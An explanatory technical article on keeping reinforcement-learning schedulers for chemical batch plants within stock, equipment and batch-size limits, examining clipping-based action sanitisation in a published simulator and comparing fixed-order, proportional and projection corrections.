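# Keeping reinforcement-learning schedulers within plant limits by correcting their actions before execution

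## What does a scheduling agent decide, and which limits must it respect?

Batch plants make chemicals, medicines and foods in separate lots. An operator fills a vessel, runs a process for some hours, empties the vessel and starts again. Scheduling such a plant means deciding when each task starts, which vessel it uses and how much material it processes, so that products are ready on time at low cost. Engineers usually solve this problem with an optimisation solver. Some researchers instead train a scheduling program, called an agent, by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The agent learns to make better decisions by trial and error, normally in a simulator of the plant.

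The agent is usually a neural network, and where it chooses batch sizes, it outputs them as continuous numbers. An ordinary network does not restrict those numbers to what the plant can do at that moment. The agent may propose a batch for a reactor that is already running, or one that needs more material than the tank holds. A common remedy is action sanitisation, in which a rule replaces each proposed action with one the plant can execute and often penalises the agent for the difference. Whether this works depends on the kind of limit.

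### A plant with two reactors

An example plant turns raw material A into an intermediate B, and B into a product C. Reactor 1 runs the reaction from A to B, which takes two hours and needs a batch of 4 to 10 tonnes. Reactor 2 runs the finishing step from B to C, which takes one hour, needs 3 to 8 tonnes of B, and yields 0.9 tonnes of C for each tonne of B. The tank for B holds at most 12 tonnes. Every hour the agent picks the size of the reaction batch and the size of the finishing batch, and a size of zero leaves that reactor idle.

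| Hour | Stock of A (t) | Stock of B (t) | Stock of C (t) | Reactor 1 | Reactor 2 | Batches started: reaction, finishing (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 0 | free | free | 8, 5 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 4.5 | busy | free | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 4.5 | free | free | 10, 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 4.5 | busy | free | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 18 | 4.5 | free | free | |

The stocks are those just before the new batches start, and nothing leaves the plant in these hours. At hour 1 no batch can start, because reactor 1 is still running and there is no B for reactor 2. A 10-tonne reaction started at hour 2 breaks no limit on stock, equipment or batch size, but two hours later its output goes into a tank that already holds 8 tonnes, and the tank overflows by 6 tonnes. Finishing could have drawn off those 6 tonnes in the meantime, but it stayed idle.

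### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is everything about the plant that affects what happens next. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes* (Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona, 2022) lists stocks of product and raw material, the availability of units, and the tasks in progress. Stocks alone are not enough because, at hour 1 above, for example, the tank for B is empty but 8 tonnes will arrive in an hour. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of nine simulated planning and scheduling problems, including two batch plants. Besides the stocks, it therefore gives the agent a list of pending outputs with their delivery times, and the demand from now to the end of the horizon.

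The *action* is the agent's decision for the period, here a pair of batch sizes. In the resource-task version of Ramanujam and colleagues' plant, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each task, which the simulator scales to a batch size. Other formulations include more decisions. In *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information* (2025), the actions also include raw-material purchases and product shipments. Breakdowns, yield losses, urgent orders and varying processing times are external disturbances.

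A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that maps a state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. After each action the simulator outputs a *reward*, a number such as sales revenue minus operating cost for that hour. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

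Many algorithms for continuous actions do this with two networks. One is the policy. The other is the *critic*, which estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeping to the policy. A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that expected return rises. In one standard form it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

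where $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. In plain words, the update makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely, and the critic supplies the estimate of which is which.

This framework, the Markov decision process, has no separate place for limits. As Mowbray and colleagues point out, it offers no explicit mechanism for handling them. The usual extension is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which adds a second signal, a cost $c$, next to the reward $r$. In the form that *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as standard, the problem is to find

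$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. The cost might be 1 in every hour in which a tank overflows and 0 otherwise. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) separates the two signals by purpose: reward measures performance at the task, cost measures safety.

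### Materials, tasks and equipment as a network

The simulator needs a model of the plant, and process engineers have two standard ones. One is the *state-task network* (STN), which Kondili, Pantelides and Sargent published in 1993. CBE30338's *State-Task Networks*, a set of university course notes, draws each material in a particular condition as a circle and each task as a rectangle, connected by arrows labelled with the fraction of a batch that comes from or goes to each material. (A "state" here is a material in a particular condition, not the state of a decision process.) A separate list gives the equipment units, their capacities and the tasks each can perform.

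The *resource-task network* (RTN), which Pantelides introduced in 1994, removes that separation. As Mostafaei et al. (2019) describe it, the RTN treats equipment, materials and utilities all alike, as resources. A task consumes some resources and produces others, and a reactor is simply a resource that the task takes at the start and gives back at the end. One balance equation then covers the whole plant:

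$$X_{r,t} = X_{r,t-1} + \sum_i \sum_{\theta=0}^{\tau_i} \left(\mu_{r,i,\theta}\, N_{i,t-\theta} + \nu_{r,i,\theta}\, b_{i,t-\theta}\right).$$

Here $X_{r,t}$ is the amount of resource $r$ once the tasks of period $t$ have started, $\tau_i$ is the processing time of task $i$, $N_{i,t}$ is 1 if task $i$ starts at $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_{i,t}$ is its batch size. The index $\theta$ counts periods since the task started. Purchases and shipments add another term.

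The *stoichiometric* coefficients $\nu$ give the amount of each material consumed (negative) or produced (positive) per tonne of batch. In the example, finishing has −1 for B at $\theta=0$ and +0.9 for C at $\theta=1$. The coefficients $\mu$ do not depend on batch size, which suits equipment, since a half-full reactor is as busy as a full one. *Efficient Scheduling of Discrete Industrial Processes through Continuous Modeling* (Lyu, Su and colleagues, 2026) works through an electric arc furnace that melts a batch of steel in two time slots. The melting task's coefficients for the furnace are −1, 0, 1, because it takes the furnace at once and releases it two slots later. Its coefficients for molten iron are 0, 0, 1, because no iron is available downstream until the melt is complete. Every steel batch is a whole unit, so this model needs only the $\mu$ terms.

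The agent's outputs depend on how the plant is modelled. In Ramanujam and colleagues' RTN plant, the agent sets one batch size per task. In their STN plant, it sets one for every pairing of a task with a piece of equipment, including pairings the plant does not allow, which the simulator must reject.

### Three limits

*Set-based Formulations for the State Task Network Scheduling Problem* (Liñán, Stinchfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the constraints of the standard STN, three of which matter throughout what follows.

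Stock must stay between a minimum and a maximum for every material and every period:

$$X_r^{\min} \le X_{r,t} \le X_r^{\max}.$$

A unit must be free before a task starts on it. If $x_{i,j,t}$ is 1 when task $i$ starts on unit $j$ at time $t$, and $\tau_{i,j}$ is the processing time, then

$$\sum_i \; \sum_{t'=t-\tau_{i,j}+1}^{t} x_{i,j,t'} \le 1 \quad \text{for every unit } j \text{ and time } t.$$

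The inner sum counts every task that started recently enough to still be running, and the total may not exceed one. In an RTN, the same rule is a stock limit on equipment. A free reactor has a stock of 1, a busy one has 0, and starting a second task on a busy reactor would lower its stock to −1.

A batch must be either zero or between its minimum and maximum size:

$$b_{i,j,t} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad V_{i,j}^{\min} \le b_{i,j,t} \le V_{i,j}^{\max}.$$

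Solvers handle the "or" with the start variable, as $V_{i,j}^{\min} x_{i,j,t} \le b_{i,j,t} \le V_{i,j}^{\max} x_{i,j,t}$. Both bounds are zero when $x=0$, and the ordinary range applies when $x=1$. The RTN in *PAMSO* (2024), a method for optimising plants over several time scales, uses the same two inequalities and sets the minimum to a fraction of the vessel's capacity.

The batch-size limit looks harmless, but it makes the *feasible set*, the set of all actions that respect every limit in the present state, non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For the reaction step, 0 and 4 tonnes are both allowed. Their midpoint, 2 tonnes, is not. With both reactors free and 8 tonnes of B in the tank, as at hour 2, the feasible pairs form four disconnected pieces:

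- the single point where both reactors stay idle;
- a line segment where only the reaction runs, at 4 to 10 tonnes;
- a line segment where only finishing runs, at 3 to 8 tonnes;
- a rectangle where both run.

Each further task with a positive minimum can double the number of pieces, so ten tasks allow up to 1,024. Idling and running a 4-tonne batch may both be good decisions, but a policy network with continuous outputs that shifts gradually from one to the other passes through sizes the reactor cannot run. The gap also complicates any correction that looks for the nearest feasible batch, since a proposal of exactly 2 tonnes is equally close to 0 and 4 tonnes.

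### Hard limits, budgets and targets

A limit on a tank or a reactor is a *hard limit*, meaning that it must hold at every step of every run. A CMDP budget is a weaker requirement, because it bounds an average over time and over episodes. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the common algorithms, all of which constrain an expectation. They include constrained policy optimisation, which enforces the budget approximately at each update, and Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty multiplier during training.

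An agent can count as feasible on average and still break plant limits often. Ramanujam and colleagues count an agent as feasible when its average cost per episode stays within a budget of 25. In their batch plants, an episode lasts 30 periods, and each stock that breaks a bound adds 1 to the cost of that period. An agent that overfilled one tank in 20 of the 30 periods would pass if it had no other violations and no corrected actions. So would an agent with nine episodes at zero cost and a tenth at 200.

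In principle, a CMDP can express a hard limit. If the cost is never negative and the budget is zero, the expected cost can meet the budget only when violations have probability zero. But a learning algorithm that estimates costs from samples and meets the budget approximately will not achieve exactly zero. One intermediate formulation, in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026), requires the expected future cost to stay under a threshold after every history the policy can reach, so a policy cannot offset a dangerous situation with calm ones elsewhere. This is stricter than one overall budget, but it is still a bound on an expectation.

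Demand is a different kind of limit, because a plant that ships too little can still physically run, though it loses money and perhaps a customer. Ramanujam and colleagues therefore penalize unmet demand in the reward for their batch plants, at 1.5 times the product's price, and leave it out of the safety cost. Similarly, when a schedule draws the stock of raw material below zero, their simulator records a purchase. These are modelling choices. The air-separation plant in the same suite counts a demand shortfall as a safety cost, and Lyu and colleagues make delivery of every batch a constraint in their steel model. A reported "violation" can therefore mean an overflowing tank in one study and a late order in another.

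### Why train an agent when solvers exist?

All three limits fit into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a solver finishes, it returns a schedule that respects every limit in the model and a proof that no better one exists, but it can take too long to finish. The review *Approximation Algorithms for Process Systems Engineering* (2019) notes that these problems are typically NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Lyu and colleagues cite a steel-plant model that had over 4,000 yes-or-no variables for 8 batches and took 30 seconds to solve. For 12 batches, it had over 7,000, and the solver could not finish in two hours. Their own reformulation typically runs ten times faster, so part of the difficulty came from how engineers had written the model.

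Slow solutions are a bigger problem when a plant faces disturbances, because a breakdown or a rush order can invalidate a schedule within minutes. In *Simulation-Optimization vs. MILP Approaches for Real-Time Scheduling of Multiproduct Batch Plants*, Pasieka and Engell (2026) gave a solver 10 or 60 seconds to reschedule a simulated plant after each update. In 4% of runs, it found no feasible schedule in time. They judge solvers competitive when conditions are stable and there is enough computing time. Otherwise, an evolutionary algorithm coupled to a simulator did better, so their result supports fast rescheduling in general more than it supports reinforcement learning.

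Learning a scheduling policy helps because it moves the computation to before the plant runs. Mowbray and colleagues train a policy on simulated uncertainty, which can take any form the engineer can sample. The trained policy then makes each decision in microseconds to milliseconds, with expected performance comparable to a solver's. In *Efficient Detailed Scheduling of Multiproduct Pipelines using Action-Decoupled Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Jian and colleagues (2026) scheduled a real fuel pipeline in China in substantially less time than the commercial solver Gurobi took on a linearised model of it. Their agent kept flow rates steadier, and its delivery accuracy came close to the exact optimum.

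On deterministic problems small enough to solve, the solver's optimum is still the standard for judging a scheduling agent. Johnn, Darvariu and Charitopoulos (2026), in *A Graph Reinforcement Learning Framework for Batch Process Scheduling in State-Task Networks*, use it as the upper bound for their agent, which reached it in 60.9% of small test cases. Their agent chooses only which task to run, each on a fixed unit of material, so the simulator can remove infeasible choices from a short list before the agent picks. Continuous batch sizes can't be listed this way. Ramanujam and colleagues also take Gurobi's optimum as the ground truth. In their one environment with random machine failures, they let the solver see every failure in advance, so its optimum is an upper bound that no scheduler working in real time could be expected to reach.

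## How is a proposed batch turned into one the plant can run?

In both batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues, the simulator corrects proposals by clipping, which moves an out-of-range number to the nearest limit. In every period, it scales each network output to a batch size, calculates the largest batch that current stocks can feed, and cuts larger proposals to that size. It cancels the batch if the stocks cannot feed even a minimum batch or if the equipment is busy. Then it takes the inputs out of stock, queues the products for later delivery, and clips every stock to its bounds.

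The paper gives formulas for most of these steps, but some are incomplete and some conflict with the surrounding text. This matters to anyone rebuilding the plant or interpreting its violation counts.

### Scaling the output

The simulator stretches the network's output $a_{i,t}$ for task $i$ in period $t$, a number between −1 and 1, linearly over the task's batch range:

$$a^{\text{scaled}}_{i,t} = \frac{a_{i,t}+1}{2}\,\left(V_i^{\max}-V_i^{\min}\right)+V_i^{\min}.$$

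If a task allows batches of 20 to 100 tonnes (invented numbers, since the paper gives no batch ranges), an output of −1 gives a proposed batch of 20 tonnes, 0 gives 60, 0.5 gives 80 and 1 gives 100. No output value corresponds to a proposal to leave the unit idle.

The simulator also sets any $a_{i,t}$ within 0.001 of zero to exactly zero, "for numerical stability", but this does not provide a way to idle. Because $a_{i,t}$ is the raw output, and a raw output of zero means 60 tonnes, the rule only rounds proposals between 59.96 and 60.04 tonnes to 60. If it were applied to the scaled batch instead, it would never take effect, because no scaled batch is below 20 tonnes. Even if the code cancelled the batch whenever the raw output was within 0.001 of zero, only a thousandth of the output range would mean idling, and outputs just outside that band would still produce batches of about 60 tonnes.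 A policy that learns by small adjustments would be unlikely to settle in such a narrow band.

### Finding the largest batch

Suppose each tonne of the batch needs half a tonne of an intermediate and half a tonne of solvent. The tank holds 30 tonnes of the intermediate and must keep at least 5. Solvent stands at 65 tonnes, also with a minimum of 5. For each input $r$, the simulator divides the stock above the minimum by the amount that one tonne of batch consumes, and it keeps the smallest result:

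$$b_{i,t} = \min_r \; \frac{1}{|\nu_{i,r}|}\,\max\left(X_{r,t}-X_r^{\min},\; 0\right).$$

The intermediate can feed $(30-5)/0.5 = 50$ tonnes and the solvent $(65-5)/0.5 = 120$. The scarcer input sets the limit, so $b_{i,t}$ is 50.

The minimum in the RTN formula needs to be restricted to the task's inputs, the resources with a negative coefficient, as it is in the STN version. As printed, it runs over every resource $r$, including the task's own product. If the product's stock were at its lower limit, the formula would give a largest batch of zero, and the plant could never start making it. The formula also divides by zero for any resource the task neither uses nor produces.

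The clipping formula itself is only half printed. It gives the case in which the batch becomes zero and leaves the ordinary case to a phrase about clipping between the batch-size bounds. The natural completion is

$$a^{\text{clip}}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b_{i,t} < V_i^{\min},\\ \min\left(a^{\text{scaled}}_{i,t},\, b_{i,t}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The upper batch limit does not need a term of its own, because the scaling already keeps proposals below it. The last check concerns equipment. If $\mathcal{K}_i$ is the set of units that task $i$ needs, then

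$$a^{\text{final}}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } X_{e,t}=0 \text{ for some } e\in\mathcal{K}_i,\\ a^{\text{clip}}_{i,t} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the agent outputs 0.5, it proposes a batch of 80 tonnes, but the plant runs 50. The correction gap, measured here as the absolute difference, is 30 tonnes. The batch that runs uses 25 tonnes of the intermediate and leaves the tank at its minimum of 5 tonnes.

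If the tank holds only 12 tonnes, the 7 tonnes above the minimum can feed a batch of 14. That is too small for the vessel, so the executed batch is zero and the gap is 80. The result is the same when the unit is busy, however full the tank is.

Both tests depend only on the state of the plant, so a batch starts whenever the unit is free and the stocks can feed 20 tonnes. The network's output affects only the size of the batch, which is at least 20 tonnes.

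### The flat part and the jump

When the unit is free and the stock is 30 tonnes, the plant runs any proposed batch between 20 and 50 tonnes unchanged. Larger proposals, up to 100 tonnes, are cut to 50. The 50-tonne limit corresponds to a raw network output of −0.25, so five-eighths of the network's output range leads to the same 50-tonne batch. If the stock is 12 tonnes or the unit is busy, the executed batch is zero whatever the agent proposes.

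A second graph, with the stock of the intermediate on the horizontal axis and the proposal fixed at 80 tonnes, has a break in it. These are some of its points:

| Stock of intermediate (t) | Largest batch the inputs allow (t) | Executed batch (t) | Gap (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 0 | 80 |
| 14.9 | 19.8 | 0 | 80 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 45 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 110 | 80 | 0 |

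No batch runs when stock is below 15 tonnes. At 15 tonnes, the executed batch jumps from 0 to 20 tonnes, then rises by 2 tonnes for every extra tonne of stock until it reaches the proposed 80. A difference of 0.1 tonnes in stock can therefore determine whether a reactor runs or stays empty for the period. The jump comes from the minimum batch size. If the minimum were zero, the executed batch would rise continuously from zero.

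The gap between the proposed and executed batch behaves differently in the two flat regions. Where the stock caps the batch at 50 tonnes, the gap is 50 tonnes for a proposal of 100 and 1 tonne for a proposal of 51, and it falls to zero when the agent proposes 50. Where the simulator cancels the batch, the gap equals the whole proposal, so the agent can reduce it from 100 tonnes to 20 by proposing the minimum batch, but no further.

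### Stocks after the correction

The simulator next subtracts what the executed batches consume. It keeps a queue $p$ of pending outputs, adds the delivery that is now due, and puts the new outputs into the queue:

$$X_r \leftarrow X_r + \sum_i \min(\nu_{i,r},0)\, a^{\text{final}}_{i,t}, \qquad X_r \leftarrow X_r + p_{r,0},$$

$$p_r \leftarrow \left(p_{r,1},\dots,p_{r,\tau_{\max}-1},\; \sum_i \max(\nu_{i,r},0)\,a^{\text{final}}_{i,t}\right).$$

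The arrows mean "becomes". The queue has one place for each period up to $\tau_{\max}$, the longest processing time of any task. Every period the entries move one place forward and the new outputs join at the back. Finally, the simulator clips each stock to its bounds:

$$X_r \leftarrow \min\left(X_r^{\max},\, \max(X_r^{\min}, X_r)\right).$$

In a real plant material above a tank's maximum does not vanish, so this last line repairs the simulator's numbers and not the schedule.

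The queue as printed ignores each task's processing time. All new outputs join at the back and wait equally long, so a one-hour step delivers as late as the slowest task in the plant. According to the text, though, each task delivers after its own specified time, $\tau_i$. For that to happen, the simulator would have to insert each output at the position that matches $\tau_i$.

The printed updates also never subtract sold product from the tank, although the reward includes revenue for demand that the product stock can cover. Taken literally, they would let the plant sell the same tonne again in the next period. The code presumably subtracts it somewhere.

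A third conflict is that the simulator is supposed to record a purchase when a raw material's stock falls below zero, but the correction limits every batch to what the stock above the minimum can feed. If that minimum is zero or more, a single task can never draw the stock below zero, so it would stop when the raw material ran out instead of triggering a purchase. Leaving raw materials out of the calculation of the largest batch, or giving them a negative minimum, would restore the purchases, but the formulas do neither.

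### Four cost terms

The charges for broken limits and for corrections go into the CMDP's cost signal, not the reward. For one period, the cost is

$$C_t = C^{\text{lb}}_t + C^{\text{ub}}_t + C^{\text{eq}}_t + \lambda_{\text{sanit}}\, C^{\text{sanit}}_t.$$

The first three terms count events. Writing $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, they are

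$$C_t^{\text{lb}} = \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{intermediates, products}} \mathbb{I}\left[X_{r,t}<X_r^{\min}\right], \qquad C_t^{\text{ub}} = \sum_{r} \mathbb{I}\left[X_{r,t}>X_r^{\max}\right],$$

$$C_t^{\text{eq}} = \sum_i\sum_{e\in\mathcal{K}_i} \mathbb{I}\left[a^{\text{final}}_{i,t}>0\right]\,\mathbb{I}\left[X_{e,t}<1\right].$$

The upper-bound term covers every resource, but the lower-bound term leaves out raw materials because a shortage of those is supposed to lead to a purchase. Both terms must use the stock levels from before the final clipping, because clipping brings every level within bounds. The equipment term is meant to detect any task that starts on a unit that is not free.

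The fourth term is the sanitisation penalty. It adds up the absolute correction gaps of all tasks (the $\ell_1$ norm, in mathematical terms):

$$C_t^{\text{sanit}} = \sum_i \left|a^{\text{final}}_{i,t}-a^{\text{scaled}}_{i,t}\right|.$$

In the example with 30 tonnes in the tank, $C_t^{\text{sanit}}$ is 30 and the correction has prevented any lower-bound breach. It always does this for a single task, because the largest batch it allows leaves each input at or above its minimum. Several tasks that draw on one tank can still overdraw it together. The correction does not check the upper bound of the tank that will receive the output, so only the upper-bound term detects overflows.

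These terms have different units. Each overflow adds 1 to the cost, however many tonnes spill, while the gap is measured in tonnes. If $\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$ were 1, the correction from 80 to 50 tonnes would add 30 to the cost, as much as 30 overflows and more than the budget of 25 for a whole episode. If $\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$ were 0.01, the same correction would add 0.3.

Ramanujam and colleagues do not give the coefficient they used. In the RTN plant, four algorithms produced policies with average rewards between −33.04 and −12.16, yet all four had a cost of exactly 71. Policies that differ this much would rarely have the same whole-number cost if the tonnes of correction added much to it. Either the coefficient was very small or zero in those tests, or the corrected proposals happened to coincide, for instance because all four policies proposed minimum batches.

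The reward depends only on executed batches. The utility bill, for instance, is the executed batch size multiplied by the utility price. In the example, an agent that proposes 80 tonnes therefore earns the same reward as one that proposes 50, and only their sanitisation penalties differ.

### Pairs of tasks and units

In the STN plant, the network's outputs form a matrix with an entry for each task $i$ and unit $e$. Each pair has its own batch range, $V_{i,e}^{\min}$ to $V_{i,e}^{\max}$. The scaling and the clipping work as before, entry by entry, and the equipment check gains a compatibility rule:

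$$a^{\text{final}}_{i,e,t} = \begin{cases} a^{\text{clip}}_{i,e,t} & \text{if } e\in\mathcal{K}_i \text{ and } X_{e,t}\neq 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{K}_i$ is the set of units on which the task may run. In the RTN plant, it is instead the set of units the task needs, all of which must be free.

Suppose the task from the example is a reaction that can run in either of two reactors but not in the dryer. All three units are free and the tank holds 12 tonnes of the intermediate, enough for a batch of 14. The reaction's row of the matrix might then look like this:

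| Unit | Batch range (t) | Raw output | Proposed batch (t) | Executed batch (t) | Gap (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor 1 | 20–100 | 0.5 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reactor 2 | 10–40 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 14 | 18.5 |
| Dryer | 10–40 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The small reactor can use a stock that the large one cannot. But the simulator corrects each entry separately and does not move the cancelled batch from reactor 1 to reactor 2, so the agent has to learn which reactor suits which stock.

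The dryer's 10 tonnes show a drawback of the matrix format. The penalty sums over all task-unit pairs, and even the lowest output proposes a minimum batch, so the agent cannot stop a forbidden pair from adding to the gap in every period. The test plant has three tasks and three units, and Ramanujam and colleagues gave each task its own unit to make the results comparable with the RTN plant. Six of the nine pairs are therefore forbidden, which makes 180 cancelled proposals over a 30-period episode. These proposals would add nothing to the penalty if both limits of the batch range for forbidden pairs were zero, but the paper does not specify those ranges.

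### Can a reactor be double-booked?

The text describes equipment in the usual way, as something a task takes and later returns, but the printed updates cannot represent this because each task has only one coefficient $\nu_{i,r}$ per resource. If a reactor's coefficient is negative, the first update removes the reactor, but $\max(\nu_{i,r},0)$ is zero, so the queue never adds it back. If the coefficient is positive, the task returns a reactor that it never took. The standard RTN balance avoids the problem by using a separate coefficient for each period after the start, such as the −1, 0, 1 of the steel furnace.

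The quantities are also wrong, because the updates multiply every coefficient by the batch size. A coefficient of −1 would make a 50-tonne batch occupy 50 reactors. The standard balance's coefficients $\mu$ would prevent this, but the printed version leaves them out. In the STN plant, the coefficients also do not depend on the unit, so a task that can run in either of two reactors would need a negative coefficient for both and would occupy both whenever it ran in one.

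The STN formulas in the 2025 preprint had an even more basic gap. The correction tests whether $X_{e,t}$ is zero, but the list of stocks contains only materials, so neither the plant's state nor the agent's observation includes equipment. When Ramanujam and colleagues published the suite in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they added equipment to that list and to the queue of pending deliveries but left the update formulas unchanged.

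The simulator must therefore handle equipment by some rule that the equations omit. If that rule follows the text, a reactor's stock is 1 when it is free and 0 when it is busy. The equipment cost is then always zero, because a nonzero cost requires a positive executed batch on a unit with a stock below 1, and the correction has already set that unit's batch to zero.

The term would be zero even for a real double booking. If two tasks need the same free reactor and the agent proposes both, each passes the check, because each check uses the stock before either task has started. The cost formula uses that same stock, in which the reactor is still free.

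The correction cancels every batch proposed for a busy unit, yet Ramanujam and colleagues report equipment violations during training in both plants. These were rare for all eight algorithms tested, though modestly more frequent for two. The paper attributes the low numbers to equipment limits being simpler than stock limits. The cancellations are a more direct explanation, but they do not explain why any violations remain.

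The simulator may count equipment violations at a different moment or from a different quantity. But if it counted after tasks had taken their units, every legitimate start would be a violation, and if it counted proposals instead of executed batches, every busy unit would add a violation in every period. Violations would be common in either case. It is also possible that a reactor's stock sometimes lies between 0 and 1, which the printed updates allow. With a coefficient of −0.01, for example, a 50-tonne batch would leave half a reactor. The correction would treat that half as available because it is not zero, and the cost formula would charge for using it because it is less than 1. The published equations do not show which explanation is correct, so the reported equipment violations are not reliable evidence of how often an agent double-booked a reactor.

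## Does it matter whether the action is clipped, rescaled, replaced or projected?

The choice of correction matters most when several tasks compete for the same stock. The batch simulator of Ramanujam and colleagues checks each proposed batch against the whole stock, ignoring the other tasks, so two batches can both pass and together need more material than the tank holds. Any rule that considers the tasks together can prevent this. Such rules differ in which task gets less material, how long the correction takes to compute, and how abruptly the executed action changes when the proposal changes slightly.

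### Two tasks and one tank

Suppose a tank holds 60 tonnes of an intermediate above its minimum, and two tasks each use one tonne of it per tonne of batch. The agent proposes 50 tonnes for task 1 and 30 tonnes for task 2. Both proposals pass when checked separately because each is below 60, but together they overdraw the tank by 20 tonnes. Under the printed formulas, the simulator then clips the stock back to its minimum, so the plant makes 20 tonnes of product from material it didn't have. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for breaking the stock limit but no sanitisation penalty, because neither batch changed.

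The simulator can fit the two batches into 60 tonnes in at least three ways. It can serve the tasks in a fixed order, so that task 1 gets its 50 tonnes and task 2 gets the remaining 10. It can multiply both proposals by the same factor, here 60/80. Or it can project the proposal, choosing the feasible pair closest to it in Euclidean distance.

| Rule | Executed batches (t) | Summed absolute gap (t) | Sum of squared gaps (t²) | Executed batches if the minimum batch is 15 t |
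|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 50 and 30 | 0 | 0 | 50 and 30, still overdrawn |
| Fixed order, task 1 first | 50 and 10 | 20 | 400 | 50 and 0 |
| Proportional scaling | 37.5 and 22.5 | 20 | 212.5 | 37.5 and 22.5 |
| Euclidean projection | 40 and 20 | 20 | 200 | 40 and 20 |

The three joint rules have the same summed absolute gap. Every pair of batches that uses exactly 60 tonnes, with neither batch larger than proposed, has a gap of 20. The penalty in the batch plants is based on this gap, so the agent would receive the same penalty under all three rules, even though the plant would make different amounts of each product.

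A minimum batch of 15 tonnes changes only the fixed-order result. Only 10 tonnes are left for task 2, so its reactor stays empty and the 10 tonnes stay in the tank. The summed gap rises to 30 tonnes and the squared gap to 900. If the simulator served task 2 first, both tasks would run at 30 tonnes. With a fixed order, the arbitrary numbering of tasks can therefore determine whether a reactor runs.

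Projection picks the feasible batches closest to the agent's proposal, but these may not be the most profitable. If task 1 earns 1 unit of money per tonne and task 2 earns 3, the projected batches earn 100, the proportional ones earn 105, and serving task 2 first earns 120. Staying close to the proposal helps if it was nearly right. A trained agent may propose sensible proportions, but an agent early in training proposes more or less random batches, so staying close to them has little value.

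### Projection as an optimisation problem

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define projection as minimising some distance to the proposed action over all actions that a safety check accepts. For batch sizes without minimums, with $a_i$ as the proposed batch of task $i$ in tonnes and $y_i$ as the executed one, the problem is

$$\min_{y}\; \sum_i (y_i-a_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |\nu_{i,r}|\,y_i \le X_{r,t}-X_r^{\min} \;\text{ for every input } r, \qquad 0\le y_i\le V_i^{\max}.$$

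For each input $r$, the sum runs over the tasks that consume it. The problem is a *quadratic programme*, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection takes this form when the distance is Euclidean and the system is control-affine, meaning that the action enters the equations of motion linearly. A stock balance meets that condition because material use is proportional to batch size.

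With one scarce input and no batch at zero or at its maximum, the solution is a formula:

$$y_i = a_i - \lambda\,|\nu_i|,$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring total consumption down to the available stock. In the example, both tasks use one tonne per tonne, $\lambda$ is 10, and each batch loses 10 tonnes. If task 2 needed only half a tonne of the intermediate per tonne of batch, the two proposals would use 65 tonnes, $\lambda$ would be 4, and the executed batches would be 46 and 28. The task that uses more of the scarce material per tonne takes the larger cut.

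The answer also depends on the units used to measure distance. Suppose task 1 has a batch range of 0 to 100 tonnes and task 2 a range of 0 to 50. One tonne of task 2 then corresponds to twice as large a change in the network's output as one tonne of task 1. If the projection minimises distance in network outputs instead of tonnes, it cuts task 1 by 16 tonnes and task 2 by 4, and the plant runs batches of 34 and 26 tonnes.

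Projection has two useful properties when the feasible set is convex. There is exactly one closest point, because if two points tied for closest, their midpoint would also be feasible and closer still. The correction also never increases the distance between two proposals, so if they are 1 tonne apart, the executed actions are at most 1 tonne apart. Both properties depend on using Euclidean distance. If distance is instead the sum of absolute gaps, every pair on the line from 30 and 30 to 50 and 10 is equally close to the proposal in the example, so a solver could return any of them.

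### What minimum batches do to it

A minimum batch size splits the feasible set into disconnected pieces, and neither property holds any longer. The quadratic programme then needs the same yes-or-no start variables that scheduling solvers use, which makes it a *mixed-integer quadratic programme*.

Projecting onto the convex set without the start variables, then cancelling any batch that comes out too small, gives a feasible action but not always the closest one. Suppose the proposals are still 50 and 30 tonnes and the minimum batch is 15, but the stock above the minimum is 25 tonnes, which is not enough to run both tasks. Ordinary projection gives 22.5 and 2.5, and cancelling the smaller batch leaves 2.5 tonnes unused. Proportional scaling gives about 15.6 and 9.4, and cancelling the smaller batch leaves 9.4 tonnes unused. The closest feasible pair is 25 and 0, which uses all 25 tonnes.

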